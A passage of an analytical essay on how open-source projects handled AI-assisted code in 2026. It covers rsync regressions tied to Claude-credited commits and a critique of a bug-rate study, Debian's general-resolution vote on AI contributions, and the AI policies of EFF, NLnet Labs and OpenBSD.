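| Tridgell withdrew the clearing of new memory after a complaint | filling all new memory with zeros, in 3.4.2 | Tridgell and Claude Opus 4.6 |

A draft security update by wangyuhang, in *[WIP]fix CVEs* reproduces the first two changes with their credits, and Debian includes the others among its patches. So Claude had a part in the changes that broke things, including the backups. One Hacker News commenter thought the fault was a coding error from 2007 that a security fix had merely exposed. Tridgell, in his repair, calls it a regression from 3.4.1.

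The credits don't show how much Claude wrote, since Claude Code adds one by default to every commit it creates. Tridgell's commit with the path checks is dated 31 December 2025, but the model credited in it is newer than those credited in his commits from March and most of April. He probably wrote a first version in December and reworked it with Claude in the spring.

The credits also don't show that Tridgell would have done better alone. He made the same kind of mistake in the function that performs the path check before he used Claude there. He wrote that function for version 3.4.0, which came out in January 2025 and contained no Claude commits. In November 2024, he used it in *receiver* (Tridgell, 2024) to stop a malicious sender from learning about files outside the destination. That check was also too strict. It rejected harmless links between directories and caused some transfers to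 fail, and no release fixed this until 3.4.3.

The compilation failure was partly deliberate. According to the commit message, the developer preferred compilation to stop with a clear error on systems without the necessary file rather than silently leave out the protection. That is a defensible decision in a security fix. The backup fault was worse because users got no warning.

Claude also helped to diagnose the fault. On 30 May, seanedwards (2026) offered a repair that Claude Code had written, *Fix --link-dest=../sibling regression from symlink-race hardening*. He had never contributed to rsync and said the work took "a bit of computer time over my morning coffee". He knew that coding agents tend to fix only the problem as reported, so he kept probing and found that the fault also affected backups without a server. The proposal included three new tests, and he checked that each failed on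 the old code.

zv-io, who maintains a Linux distribution, found the result hard to trust. He objected that busy maintainers would struggle to review 500 lines of Claude's output and asked for a clear explanation of the cause and a minimal fix. seanedwards agreed to make the proposal easier to read. On 3 June Tridgell merged a repair of his own instead, which measures paths from the module's top directory, as seanedwards had proposed. Its description refers to the earlier pull request. The stranger's code never went in, but the diagnosis was useful to someone who already knew the program.

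### Bugs per ten commits

The four faults don't show whether rsync has become buggier overall. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* charts the regressions after each release, as a user of Lobsters, another discussion site for programmers, had wished somebody would. It uses bug reports from GitHub, an older bug database and the mailing list, and counts those from GitHub and the mailing list against whichever release was newest at the time. It then calculates the number of bugs per ten commits in each release.

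Two releases contained commits credited to Claude. Version 3.4.2 had 4 bugs in 50 commits, or 0.80 per 10 commits, and version 3.4.3 had 23 in 34, or 6.76 per 10. The two rates average 3.78, compared with 7.59 for the 35 earlier releases in the data. The author also compared this average with that of every possible pair of earlier releases, and 271 of the 595 pairs (46%) averaged 3.78 or more. The author concluded that the Claude releases were "statistically indistinguishable" from the others.

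The author openly takes sides. A revised version, *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?*, describes the criticism as "spurious anti-AI hate". Anyone can still use the published table to check the argument, which has several weaknesses.

The comparison of pairs was very unlikely to show the two Claude releases as unusual. Statisticians normally call a result unusual if fewer than 5% of cases are as extreme. Version 3.4.1 has a rate of 113.33, because 102 bugs were counted against only nine commits. The 34 pairs that include it all average more than 56, and they make up more than 5% of the total. To count as unusual, the two Claude releases would have needed an average of about 57. That would have taken roughly 385 bugs in version 3.4.3 alone, so it could have had 200 and still counted as normal.

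The high rates in the earlier history also come from a few releases. Nine have rates above 9, and all but one of the 271 pairs include at least one of them. Seven of those nine were current for more than nine months, so they had far longer to collect reports. Version 3.4.1 was current for 468 days, and many of its 102 bugs must have been in older code, since the release changed so little. The author nevertheless presents it as a broken release that nobody noticed because there was no AI to blame.

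Dividing faults by commits can also hide an increase in faults. If Claude lets a maintainer make twice as many changes, and each is as likely to be faulty as before, the rate stays the same but users get twice as many faults, which is what they complained about. Commits that only add tests also lower the rate.

Finally, 3.4.2 is hardly a Claude release, since only 9 of its 50 commits credit Claude, compared with 28 of 34 in 3.4.3. Averaging the two mostly hides 3.4.3, the release that people were angry about.

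### Bugs per day

Another measure is the number of bugs per day while each version was the newest, based on release dates from rsync's website (2026). The author's page appeared in June, before version 3.4.4, so 3.4.3 had been out for at most 19 days.

| Version | Days as newest | Bugs | Per ten commits | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | 33 | 64 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| 3.2.1 | 12 | 9 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
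| 3.2.2 | 33 | 20 | 3.45 | 0.61 |
| 3.2.5 | 26 | 12 | 2.26 | 0.46 |
| 3.2.7 | 534 | 128 | 21.33 | 0.24 |
| 3.3.0 | 283 | 76 | 20.00 | 0.27 |
| 3.4.1 | 468 | 102 | 113.33 | 0.22 |
| 3.4.2 | 22 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 3.4.3 | 19 at most | 23 | 6.76 | 1.2 or more |

Version 3.4.1, which looked by far the worst, now looks ordinary, and 3.4.3 stands out because its bug reports arrived at about five times the daily rate of the long-lived versions. Part of that is normal, because people find the most obvious faults in the first days after a release. Version 3.4.0, for example, received six reports in the day before Tridgell replaced it. The fairest comparison is with other versions that lasted only a few weeks, and 3.4.3 still received reports about twice as fast as 3.2.1 and 3.2.2. Only 3.0.0 was clearly worse over a similar period, and that was a major new version with 909 commits.

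Publicity probably inflated the count for 3.4.3. Thousands of people heard in late May that rsync might be broken, and some must have gone looking for faults or reported ones they would otherwise have put up with. Several reports can also describe the same fault. Four of the issues that version 3.4.4 closed were about the compilation failure.

Other errors make Claude look better. The complaint that led Tridgell to undo the memory change would count against 3.4.3, because it has a higher number than a pull request he merged on 3 June, even though the change arrived in 3.4.2. Version 3.4.2 looks so good partly because Tridgell replaced it after 22 days, before people had found all its faults.

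The reports therefore suggest that 3.4.3 was a worse release than most, but they can't separate the possible causes. It was an urgent security release that changed how rsync opens files, Claude helped to write most of it, and hardly anyone outside the project had tried it. A better study would count the distinct faults found within about 30 days of each release and trace each one to the commit that introduced it. That would show whether changes made with Claude fail more often than similar changes made without it.

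Critics have not yet shown that Claude made rsync less reliable, though the analysis doesn't rule it out. The most convincing account came from a Lobsters user called jbert, who argued that AI had uncovered more vulnerabilities, which forced more changes than usual and so caused more regressions. This fits with the project's own explanation that its tests covered too few cases and that the secrecy of a security release prevents wide testing beforehand. But Claude also let one retired programmer attempt so much at once, so its speed may have contributed to the regressions even if its code was no worse than his.

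### Users who never installed 3.4.3

Most Linux users get rsync from a distribution. Many distributions respond to a vulnerability by copying the security fixes into the older version they already ship, rather than moving to a new one. As a result, the fixes and the bugs in them reached people whose rsync still had an old version number.

Debian's security team prepared its update on 18 May, two days before the public release. The updated package kept the version number 3.4.1 but included the new path checks and the clearing of newly allocated memory. Debian also backported the fixes to version 3.2.7 in its older release. SUSE added the change from Tridgell's *zero all new memory from allocations* (2026) to version 3.1.3, which dates from 2018. Ubuntu's security update caused several regressions, which Ubuntu corrected in four releases on 8 June, according to *USN-8349-2* (2026).

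A user who wanted to avoid code written with Claude, even one on an older package, would have had to refuse the security update or find someone to rewrite the fixes without AI. Refusing the update would have been a bad choice, because one of the flaws let any malicious server crash an rsync client that copied from it.

Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, apologised and, to help the distributions, supplied corrected patches for versions 3.2.7 and 3.4.1. He also started a private mailing list for early testing of the next security release. New members need someone he trusts to vouch for them, which keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws but also limits the number of testers.

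Fedora's packager withdrew version 3.4.3 and moved on to 3.4.4. In the comments on the Fedora update *rsync-3.4.4-1.fc44* (2026), one tester warned that the automatic tests had missed the earlier failures and that new regression reports were still coming in. The packager answered that nobody could test every use, and that 3.4.4 had passed the larger set of tests for Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Enterprise Linux 10 went straight from 3.4.1 to 3.4.4, judging by *import UBI rsync-3.4.4-1.el10_2*, a record from AlmaLinux, a free rebuild of Red Hat's system.

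### A larger team and version 3.5.0

Version 3.5.0, released in August 2026, fixed 33 security issues, more than five times as many as 3.4.3. Several again let a local attacker use symbolic links to redirect rsync to other files. The most severe let an attacker get past a server's access rules by faking their network address. Another was publicly reported in 2021 as a speed problem, and a tester later recognised that an attacker could use it to overload a server.

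These numbers support Tridgell's claim that he could not keep up alone, though by then he had help. In rsync's changelog, he thanks six people who joined the project's administrators and helped to sort reports, write tests and review changes. They included Mackerras and Omar Elsayed, who had reported the memory leak that 3.4.3 fixed. The security company Trail of Bits contributed tests and reports, and the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman gave advice and reported flaws. The team also wrote down how to tell a security flaw from expected behaviour, a distinction Tridgell found surprisingly difficult.

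Each security fix in 3.5.0 comes with a test that fails on the old code, a practice that Baltes and colleagues recommend for AI-written tests. That failure shows that the test detects the flaw, but not that the fix leaves everything else working. Version 3.4.3 had also shipped with new tests for its security fixes. Tests of the ways people normally use rsync would have prevented the broken backups.

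This time Debian's packager, Samuel Henrique, warned users about changes that were likely to break existing setups and explained how to restore the old behaviour. One of the changes is that many rsync options no longer follow a link unless it belongs to the administrator or to the person running rsync. Debian's notice also describes a new regression. Some users generate a list of files to skip while the command is running, and the new path check could not read such a list. No fix had been released by mid-August, so Henrique advised people to write the list to an ordinary file first.

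That fault is less harmful than the one in May, because rsync reports an error instead of silently filling a disk. But it is the third time since January 2025 that a stricter path check has broken a legitimate use of rsync. Tridgell made the first change without Claude and the second with it, and the third came after the project had gained more reviewers and a much larger test suite.

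## Debian: developers vote on AI-assisted work

Torvalds could settle the kernel's position on AI himself, but Debian's leader cannot do the same for Debian. The project's 1,045 developers elect the leader every year and decide questions like this by a separate vote. In August 2026 they ranked eight proposals, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted contributions to a statement that such contributions need no special rules. Ubuntu and many other distributions build on Debian's packages (Linuxiac, *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*, 2026), so the choice mattered outside Debian too.

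### How a general resolution works

Debian calls such a vote a general resolution. Developers can use one to state the project's position or to amend its founding documents. Past resolutions have covered the software that starts the system, non-free firmware and Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation.

A developer's proposal goes on the ballot if at least five others second it. Other developers can add rival proposals in the same way. The last option is always "none of the above".

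Voters number the options in order of preference and may give several the same number. If a developer marks Proposal E as 1, B as 2, and both F and H as 3, the ballot counts as a vote for E over the other three and for B over F and H, but it does not affect the contest between F and H. Any option the developer leaves blank ranks below all the numbered ones.

The project secretary first drops any option that too few voters prefer to "none of the above". The minimum depends on the number of developers and was 49 voters in 2026. The secretary then drops any option that lacks the required majority over "none of the above". Most options need only more votes for than against, but a change to the Social Contract, Debian's founding promises to its users and to free software, needs three votes in favour for each one against. Finally, the secretary compares the remaining options in pairs, and an option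 that beats every other one wins. If the results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the secretary discards the narrowest defeats until one option is left, but this was not needed in 2026.

### Two years of argument

In May 2024, a few weeks after Gentoo's ban, Tiago Bortoletto Vaz asked Debian's developers how they felt about moving in the same direction. Vaz agreed with Gentoo's reasons but thought Debian still had many unanswered questions.

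The first formal proposal, in April 2025, concerned AI models rather than the code they write. Debian's main archive accepts only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require source code. Mo Zhou's proposal, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have ruled that a model released under a free licence does not meet the guidelines if its makers withhold the original training data or the training program. Zhou left open whether such models could go into Debian's section for non-free software. Eight developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it before a vote.

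In the discussion of Zhou's text, Russ Allbery wrote that he worked on free software to give "freedom and control to human beings", not to make something easier for Google's model. Aigars Mahinovs answered that language models can give people freedom and control too.

Thorsten Glaser's counter-proposal would also have covered the models' output. Under it, a model-generated work could be no more free than the model itself, so code written with a proprietary assistant could not enter the main archive. When he resubmitted the proposal in February 2026, another developer replied that it would shut out the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and everything that depends on them. Debian could hardly ship a system without them. None of the restrictive proposals on the later ballot would have imposed rules on upstream projects, the outside projects whose software Debian packages.

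The ethical argument had flared up a month earlier in a technical thread about package uploads. In *"AI" is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale*, Ian Jackson (2026) called generative AI an environmental disaster, an investment scam, a theft from creators and a way of impoverishing workers. Jackson also complained that AI companies' scrapers, which collect training data, were taking down Salsa, Debian's code-hosting site.

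Lucas Nussbaum, on the other side of that thread, drafted a resolution in February to allow AI-assisted contributions. He disclosed in the draft that AI tools had improved the text and suggested one of its points. One respondent said that he had played down the ethical issues and that Debian should take a clear stand against generative AI. Harlan Lieberman-Berg urged everyone to wait, because a vote would be divisive, "even schismatic". Nussbaum thought developers should agree to disagree about AI in general and work out how to cooperate anyway. Sean Whitton agreed that it was time to try, but thought the particular technology mattered because the sceptics object to how companies make these models.

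Matthias Geiger, with help from Jesse Rhodes, started the formal process on 22 July by proposing a ban on AI-assisted contributions, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Seven rival proposals followed.

### The eight proposals

Debian's official page, *General Resolution* (2026), has the full texts. They apply to work done for Debian itself, such as packaging, documentation and Debian's own programs.

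| Proposal | Proposer | AI-assisted work | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Matthias Geiger | ban, through the Social Contract | not applicable |
| B | Lucas Nussbaum | allow on conditions | expected for significant use |
| C | Ian Jackson | discourage, and ban AI in messages to people | compulsory |
| D | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | allow on conditions, without endorsement | expected |
| E | Marc Haber | treat like any other work | encouraged |
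| F | Tobias Frost | discourage but allow | encouraged |
| G | Gard Spreemann | ban AI output, but allow AI for research and criticism | no rule |
| H | Holger Levsen | discourage because of the climate, but allow | appreciated |

Geiger, whose eight seconders included Jackson, gave four reasons for Proposal A. Debian refuses human work with an unclear licence, and he saw no reason to make an exception for a model's output. He expected models to mix packaging conventions from different decades and to invent copyright information. He also thought newcomers who depend on a model would not learn enough to replace developers who burn out. Finally, he objected that AI companies had scraped the web without regard for licences, at times making parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable. Geiger admitted that a ban could be hard to enforce but trusted developers to follow it in good faith.

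Spreemann's Proposal G was narrower. A developer could ask a model to explain code or look for a bug, but would have to write the fix themselves. Spreemann was concerned about fairness, because the person using AI saves time while other people do the extra checking. The proposal drew on the policies of the GCC compiler and the Rust programming language.

Jackson's Proposal C contained the most charges against AI, including fraud, harm to users' mental health and ownership by "horrible people and companies". But Jackson accepted that a complete ban was impractical while upstream projects used AI, and for code only asked contributors to avoid it. The proposal's binding rules required people to write their own emails, bug reports and posts on Debian's shared blog, disclose any use of AI in Debian work, and respect a maintainer's decision to refuse AI-assisted contributions. Anyone who broke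 these rules would face disciplinary action.

Levsen argued for Proposal H because AI speeds up the destruction of the planet, which he said should be "a deal-breaker". He rejected the objection that other activities pollute more, saying this was a reason to do more about the climate, not less. Proposal H condemned the use of AI but not its users, and Levsen described it as only a position statement. It had 17 seconders, more than any other proposal. Frost's Proposal F gave nearly the same advice for broader reasons, including privacy, copyright and the health of free software communities. It also confirmed that maintainers could refuse AI-assisted work.

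Nussbaum's Proposal B would require contributors to check that the AI tool's terms did not restrict the output, and that they had the right to submit any third-party code in it. Contributors should also understand the change, be able to justify it, and discuss bulk changes beforehand. Bécue's Proposal D was similar but shorter. He thought a ban would be counter-productive and impossible to enforce. His proposal would also require the person submitting the work to sign it themselves.

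### The count

Voting ran from 15 to 28 August, and 425 developers took part, a turnout of 41%. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) gives the figures for every pair of options.

| Proposal | Preferred to "none of the above" | Preferred "none of the above" | Preferred E to this proposal | Preferred this proposal to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 144 | 257 | 287 | 115 |
| B | 267 | 139 | 203 | 148 |
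| C | 176 | 230 | 272 | 127 |
| D | 259 | 146 | 232 | 115 |
| E | 281 | 126 | – | – |
| F | 276 | 133 | 210 | 130 |
| G | 213 | 192 | 251 | 139 |
| H | 225 | 176 | 244 | 154 |

Proposals A and C lost to "none of the above" and dropped out. A needed a three-to-one majority, but it would have failed under an ordinary majority as well. Haber's Proposal E beat every other option. B came second, beating F by only 178 votes to 173.

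Some press reports also give a figure of 64%, which matches some of the pairwise results, such as the 251 of 390 voters who preferred E to G, but doesn't measure E's overall support. The tally has no overall percentage because voters ranked the options instead of choosing one. Of the 407 voters who had a preference between E and "none of the above", 69% preferred E, and they made up 66% of everyone who voted.

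### What the winning text changes

Under Haber's text, Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what a model produces, and change it where necessary. Uploading it blindly goes against Debian's practices, so vibe coding is ruled out. Contributors should not give unpublished security flaws, private messages or passwords to an outside AI service without explicit permission. They should also discuss mass changes with the project first.

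Most of this restates existing rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, notes that the project relies entirely on human review to guard against AI's faults and has added no new check. She also sees a tension over licensing, because Debian requires a clear licence for everything in its archive but the new statement takes no position on the legal status of a model's output.

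Haber left that question to contributors, who should avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". The kernel's signature rule has the same weakness. Debian's risk of copying lies mainly in the programs it writes itself, since packaging consists largely of short build instructions.

### The case for a ban and the replies

Mahinovs supported E, and in *Optimistic take on AI* (2026) he attacked the copyright argument for A. He argued that if nobody can be sure AI-assisted code is lawful, Debian should also refuse such code from upstream, go back to older versions of the Linux kernel, and reject security fixes for flaws that AI found. The last point goes too far, because a person can write a fix for a flaw that a model found. The rest of the argument is strong, because Debian distributes the kernel just as it distributes its own packaging, so banning AI-assisted code only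 in the packaging would leave most of its legal exposure in place.

The same argument is weaker against Geiger's other reasons. Debian can decide how its own members treat newcomers, even though it can't decide how kernel developers do. Spreemann's point about unpaid checking also applies to Debian's own reviewers, whatever happens upstream.

Geiger's evidence on quality was old. One source was a 2023 news article on chatbot errors, and Mahinovs thought the problems Geiger listed had disappeared at least a year before the vote. By 2026 an agent could build a package and correct its own errors, so it would catch many of the mistakes Geiger described. Invented copyright information is harder to catch, because a wrong author's name doesn't stop a package from building.

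Geiger worried that newcomers would not learn, while Raphaël Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, worried that a complete refusal of AI would put them off. He expects part of the next generation to learn programming, and even Debian packaging, with language models. Both could be right, because a rule that attracts more beginners may still produce fewer people able to review. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers with an assistant learned less about a new library, gives some support to Geiger. Neither side had figures on who joins Debian and who stays.

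Levsen's climate argument divided people who shared his concern. Hertzog cares about climate change too but could not see how a statement from Debian would help. Mahinovs objected that Debian has never required contributors to use sustainable electricity for anything else, and would prefer a policy on the sustainability of Debian's data centres. Levsen did not estimate how much energy Debian's own use of AI consumes, and even Geiger concedes that individual sessions do not directly use massive resources. Like the consent objection, the climate argument is therefore mainly about supporting the AI industry.

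Joey Hess (2026) raises a different worry in *Debian and the sirens*. Hess was a Debian developer for 18 years and wrote debhelper, a set of tools that reduced the long build instructions in each package to a few lines. He writes that if he had had a language model thirty years ago, he might have generated the long version instead. He fears that assistants will remove the incentive to simplify Debian, because nobody will mind repetitive work that a machine does. This is plausible, but his own example only partly supports it. Three unnecessary lines survived in thousands of packages because of a legalistic reading of Debian's policy, not because removing them was too much work.

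### Whether to require disclosure

Under Proposals B and D, contributors would have been expected to label AI-assisted work, and Proposal C would have introduced penalties for failing to do so. The winning text only encourages labeling.

Mahinovs, one of the project's more enthusiastic supporters of AI, accepted that labels help reviewers know to look for different kinds of mistakes than they would expect from a person. Labels also let people who object to AI avoid it. Frost wanted disclosure for that reason, as a courtesy that did not imply a lower standard of work. Finally, labels help anyone who has to find AI-assisted changes later, which was the original purpose of the kernel's credit lines.

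Pogorelec writes that without labels, a reviewer has only the change itself to judge. She cites an analysis of more than 300 code repositories by the company OX Security, which found that AI-written code was no worse per line but that there was much more of it. Labels do not reduce that volume, but they may help a tired reviewer decide what to read first.

The main argument against compulsory labelling is that nobody can enforce it, as Babka said of the kernel's credit lines. It is also unclear which work the rule would cover. Bécue noted that people may use AI-based line completion without realising it is AI, and would have trusted them to judge when a label was necessary.

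Mahinovs also argued that F, by letting maintainers refuse all AI-assisted work, gave contributors a reason to hide it and could deprive users of a good security patch when a contributor was honest. The problem is worse under C, which required disclosure and also let maintainers refuse the work. A contributor who disclosed AI use could lose the patch, while one who concealed it risked discipline only if caught.

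Yet labels are of little use to objectors who aren't allowed to reject the labelled work. A disclosure rule therefore can't easily serve both reviewers, who need contributors to be candid, and objectors, who want to turn the work away. Debian's voluntary rule doesn't punish contributors for being candid, but it leaves objectors dependent on other people's goodwill. Nussbaum has followed his own advice. His comparison of the ballot options, *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), opens with a notice that a language model helped write it and that it may contain errors.

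The vote doesn't show how many developers want compulsory labels. E beat B by 203 to 148, the closest thing to a direct test, but B also listed concerns about AI's effects on society and the environment that E left out. Some voters may have chosen between them for that reason.

### Ethical objectors who voted to allow AI

Hertzog had ethical objections to AI but did not support restricting it in Debian, so the result does not show that most developers have no such objections. He would make AI disappear if he could, forbid scraping for training data, and allow new data centres only with enough new renewable energy to run them. But he did not want to divide Debian or drive people away, and he knew developers who might leave if the project banned AI and others who might leave if it didn't. He ranked B and D first, then F and H, and put E below all four because it ignored the concerns. All three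 restrictive proposals came below "none of the above".

In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Wouter Verhelst (2026) calls the present state of language models disastrous because of the energy they use and AI companies' disregard for licences and for the people who run websites. He doesn't think these faults are inherent in the technology, so he disliked option A, which would have put a ban into a document that is deliberately hard to change, and found option H closest to his view.

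The tally suggests that many others combined the same opinions. Of the 425 people who voted, 225 ranked H, which condemned the use of AI, above "none of the above", and 281 ranked E above it, so at least 81 preferred both to no decision. Andreas Tille seconded both H and B, which allows AI-assisted work, and Levsen himself seconded D. Seconding a proposal only helps to put it on the ballot, but these people probably did not all see a contradiction between objecting to AI and letting colleagues use it.

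More surprisingly, G also beat "none of the above", by 213 to 192. A small majority of those with a preference preferred banning AI output to leaving the question open, though some may just have wanted to end the argument.

The ballot was secret, so most voters' reasons are unknown, and 59% of developers did not vote. Voters gave a full ban little support and preferred a neutral statement to a critical one. The count doesn't show how many of them see nothing wrong with how companies train models and how many, like Hertzog, think a vote in Debian is the wrong way to oppose it.

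### After the vote

Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded proposals A, C, G and H, resigned. In a message quoted in It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, Le Gonidec refused to be "seen as a part of Debian under these new rules" and said that neutrality in the face of fascism is active collaboration. Debian's membership record shows that Le Gonidec moved to emeritus status, which is for retired developers, on 29 August, the day after voting closed. Bécue, who had proposed D, approved the change. Hess, who had left Debian twelve years earlier, wrote that he would be leaving soon if he were still a member.

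Outside the project, some readers on the social network X called the distribution "Slopian" and talked of switching to BSD. Their posts are a poor guide to what Debian's users will do. Lieberman-Berg's fear of a schism has not come true so far, although developers could stop contributing without announcing it.

Debian's list of votes had no newer resolution in September. Haber's text allows the project's position to change without another vote if developers reach a consensus, and Hertzog has suggested two additions. One would discourage the use of models from companies that behave unethically, though he isn't sure that any good ones exist. The other would confirm that each maintainer or team may refuse AI-assisted contributions to its own packages. The winning text doesn't mention this right, but Debian's constitution already lets developers make decisions about their own work, so maintainers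 can probably refuse anyway. However, they now have to rely on contributors to tell them which work is AI-assisted.

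## Rules set by other makers of privacy and security software

Debian held a vote because a thousand developers with different views share one archive, but a small organisation can write down what its reviewers will accept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts AI-assisted code from people who understand it. NLnet Labs, whose software helps run the internet's naming and routing systems, refuses AI-written code but welcomes reports of flaws that a model found. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built around security, objected to an AI-written driver in March 2026 because they thought nobody could license it.

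### EFF: understand the code, write the comments

EFF is an American non-profit that campaigns and goes to court for civil liberties online. It also makes Certbot, which sets up encrypted connections for websites, and Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks companies that track people from site to site. Certbot usually runs with full control of the web server, so a bad change to it could do a lot of damage.

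In February 2026 EFF published rules for contributors to its projects. Contributors must understand the code they submit, and a person must write the comments and documentation. EFF also asks contributors to disclose their use of AI so that its maintainers can spend their time wisely.

Comments are notes in the source code that explain it to other programmers. Contributors have to work out what the code does to write them, so this part of the rule helps to enforce the other. A contributor could still reword a chatbot's explanation of its own code, but doing that carefully would teach them something about the change.

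EFF gives practical reasons for its rules. It says model-written code looks much like a person's but often contains hidden bugs, and reviewing it exhausts small teams. EFF is mainly worried about well-intentioned people, who may submit code with invented or missing parts without realising it. If they can't explain the code, the maintainer ends up rewriting it.

EFF considered a complete ban on AI tools impractical to enforce because so many people use them. It also said that banning a tool went against its general ethos.

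EFF writes that AI tools raise "privacy, censorship, ethical, and climatic concerns for many". It sees these concerns as a continuation of harmful practices at large technology companies, which it accuses of putting profits before people. However, EFF does not limit which model contributors may use, so those who understand their code can write it with the products of the companies it criticises.

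EFF doesn't think extending copyright would solve the problem. It has argued elsewhere that if developers had to license all their training data, only the largest companies could afford to build models. This is a serious argument against one legal remedy, but it doesn't settle whether the companies wronged the programmers whose work they used. In its post, EFF expresses sympathy for contributors who hold the consent objection, but its rule doesn't protect them.

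### NLnet Labs: reports yes, code no

NLnet Labs is a Dutch non-profit. Its best-known program, Unbound, is a resolver. It looks up the numerical address of the computer behind a name, such as a website's, and stores the answer for a while. An attacker who gets a resolver to store a false answer can send all its users to the wrong machine. NLnet Labs also makes Routinator, which checks signed records of which network may announce which internet addresses, so that routers can ignore false announcements.

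The organisation had little experience with outsiders' code before AI. Band (2026), in *Maintaining the love for coding in the time of AI*, explains that it works on obscure subjects in small teams, almost like a company, with a roadmap and scheduled releases. In 25 years it received few outside contributions beyond small bug fixes and typo corrections.

Larger contributions occasionally came, mostly from organisations that had adapted Unbound to their own needs and were tired of reapplying their changes to every new version. The team discussed the design with them before accepting anything. Sometimes it preferred to rewrite the feature from scratch, as it did for an agreed fee with Serve Stale, which lets Unbound answer from expired data when it can't get fresh data.

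The developers treat each other the same way. When one of them builds a feature, another reads it line by line, both to find mistakes and to be able to maintain it later. Band credits this care for Unbound lasting almost 20 years without a complete rewrite.

Coding assistants changed outside contributions within about a year. Band describes a user who tells an agent to implement an entire internet standard in Cascade, another NLnet Labs program, and to stop only when all the tests pass. After a coffee break, the user has 4,000 lines of plausible code that may partly work. But the standard leaves some design choices open, and the agent has made them without asking anyone.

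Band calls such a gift a "free puppy" because the giver means well but the recipient has to look after it for years. He would still accept a contribution if the contributor could discuss its design, but he reports that contributors have almost always answered questions about the code with some form of "I dunno".

Vulnerability reports have taken even more of the team's time. In April 2026, NLnet Labs (2026) wrote on Mastodon that handling them, both real flaws and false alarms, had become a full-time job for the entire Unbound team. It conceded that the work arguably made Unbound more secure, but said it was delaying new features. NLnet Labs pays no bounty, so rewards can't explain the large number of reports, as they partly could for curl.

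The rules under which the teams now work are in NLnet Labs' *LLM POLICY* (2026), last revised in June:

- A person must write all code and documentation. This excludes the output of language models and of "other probabilistic tools".
- People may use a model to analyse or review code and to look for flaws, but they must verify what it tells them.
- Anyone who uses a model for a bug report, a vulnerability report or a forum post must disclose it.
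- A report may include a fix that a model suggested, because the fix can help the team locate the fault.

The team may, without warning, close or delete anything that breaks these rules. It also wants people to discuss new features before opening a pull request, which would prevent most of the unsolicited generated code that Band describes.

NLnet Labs has an unusually strict policy on translation. Loupe lets contributors translate their reports with a language model, but NLnet Labs discourages this because a model may add or change things and confuse the discussion. It prefers ordinary machine translation, or a message in the writer's own language if they can't judge the translation.

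The policy does not mention copyright or training data. Its stated reason for disclosure is that the team wants to deal with people, not models, and Band refuses generated code because somebody must be able to answer for its design. NLnet Labs could therefore keep its ban even if every court declared AI output lawful to use. Better models would weaken the case for the ban only if contributors also understood what they were sending.

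The policy also leaves out the developers' enjoyment of their work, although Band put "the love for coding" in his title. His description of the old way of working suggests that the appeal lay in discussion with colleagues, who argue over coding style and line width and sometimes have to find the courage to tell each other that a data format is a bad idea. Reviewing a stranger's generated code takes similar work without these conversations. This is a practical concern as well as a personal one, because Unbound has a small team of specialists and would be in trouble if they lost interest.

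NLnet Labs also loses less from a ban than most projects would, because it never depended on volunteers' code. It questions everyone who sends a large change, so it is more likely than Debian or QEMU to notice when a contributor didn't write the change. CryptPad, an encrypted office suite whose core team also does most of the work, follows a similar practice without a formal rule. Dubost and Mouhartem (2026) write in *Temporary AI Policy for CryptPad Development* that the developers have used models to search for security flaws but have not had agents write features, and that they drop contributions that are too difficult to review.

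### OpenBSD and the ext4 driver

Theo de Raadt split OpenBSD from NetBSD in 1995 and still leads the project. Its developers also write OpenSSH, which most administrators use to log in to servers. Like NetBSD, OpenBSD uses permissive licences.

In September 2025 Thomas de Grivel began writing an OpenBSD driver for ext4, the usual file system on Linux. A file system driver tracks where each file is on a disk and runs inside the kernel, so a mistake can destroy data or let a specially prepared USB stick crash the machine. De Grivel used Claude Code and wrote in *Started working on OpenBSD ext4fs implementation* (2025) that he was completely new to kernel programming.

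De Grivel kept a public log, *OpenBSD ext4fs update* (2025). In October the driver could open a test disk but kept crashing the system, and he asked for help. By 13 March 2026 it could read and write files. Within five more days it reached 600 megabytes a second on a fast disk, compared with 830 for OpenBSD's own file system, and it could recover a disk that Linux had not shut down cleanly. He published a patch and planned to send it to the project's mailing lists.

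On 23 March he announced that he would remove the AI-generated code. He wrote that OpenBSD's developers seemed to think "no AI code can be copyrighted by a human", which he found far-fetched but possible. He had earlier described the driver as "pure AI", checked by his own reviews and tests, so little of it may have remained without that code.

The developers question whether anyone can license AI-generated code. Copyright law recognises only people as authors, so a model can't own the code it writes. If the person who prompted the model doesn't own the code either, they can't license it, and OpenBSD doesn't get the permission it needs to distribute it.

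People objected at the time that if nobody owns the code, nobody's permission is needed. OpenBSD's copyright policy is consistent with this view, since it accepts material that is truly in the public domain after a review of each case. Unlike a GPL project, OpenBSD would also lose little by including unowned code.

The claim that no one can own AI-assisted code is also too broad. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide by the Free Software Foundation Europe, treats human authorship as a matter of degree and lists the United Kingdom and Ireland as exceptions to the usual requirement. Under a 1988 British law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements for it. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that prompts alone are generally not enough for copyright, but that people can own the parts they wrote, rearranged or edited. Under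 the American approach, de Grivel's prompting, testing and refusals probably gave him little to own. A programmer who rewrote half the driver would have a stronger claim.

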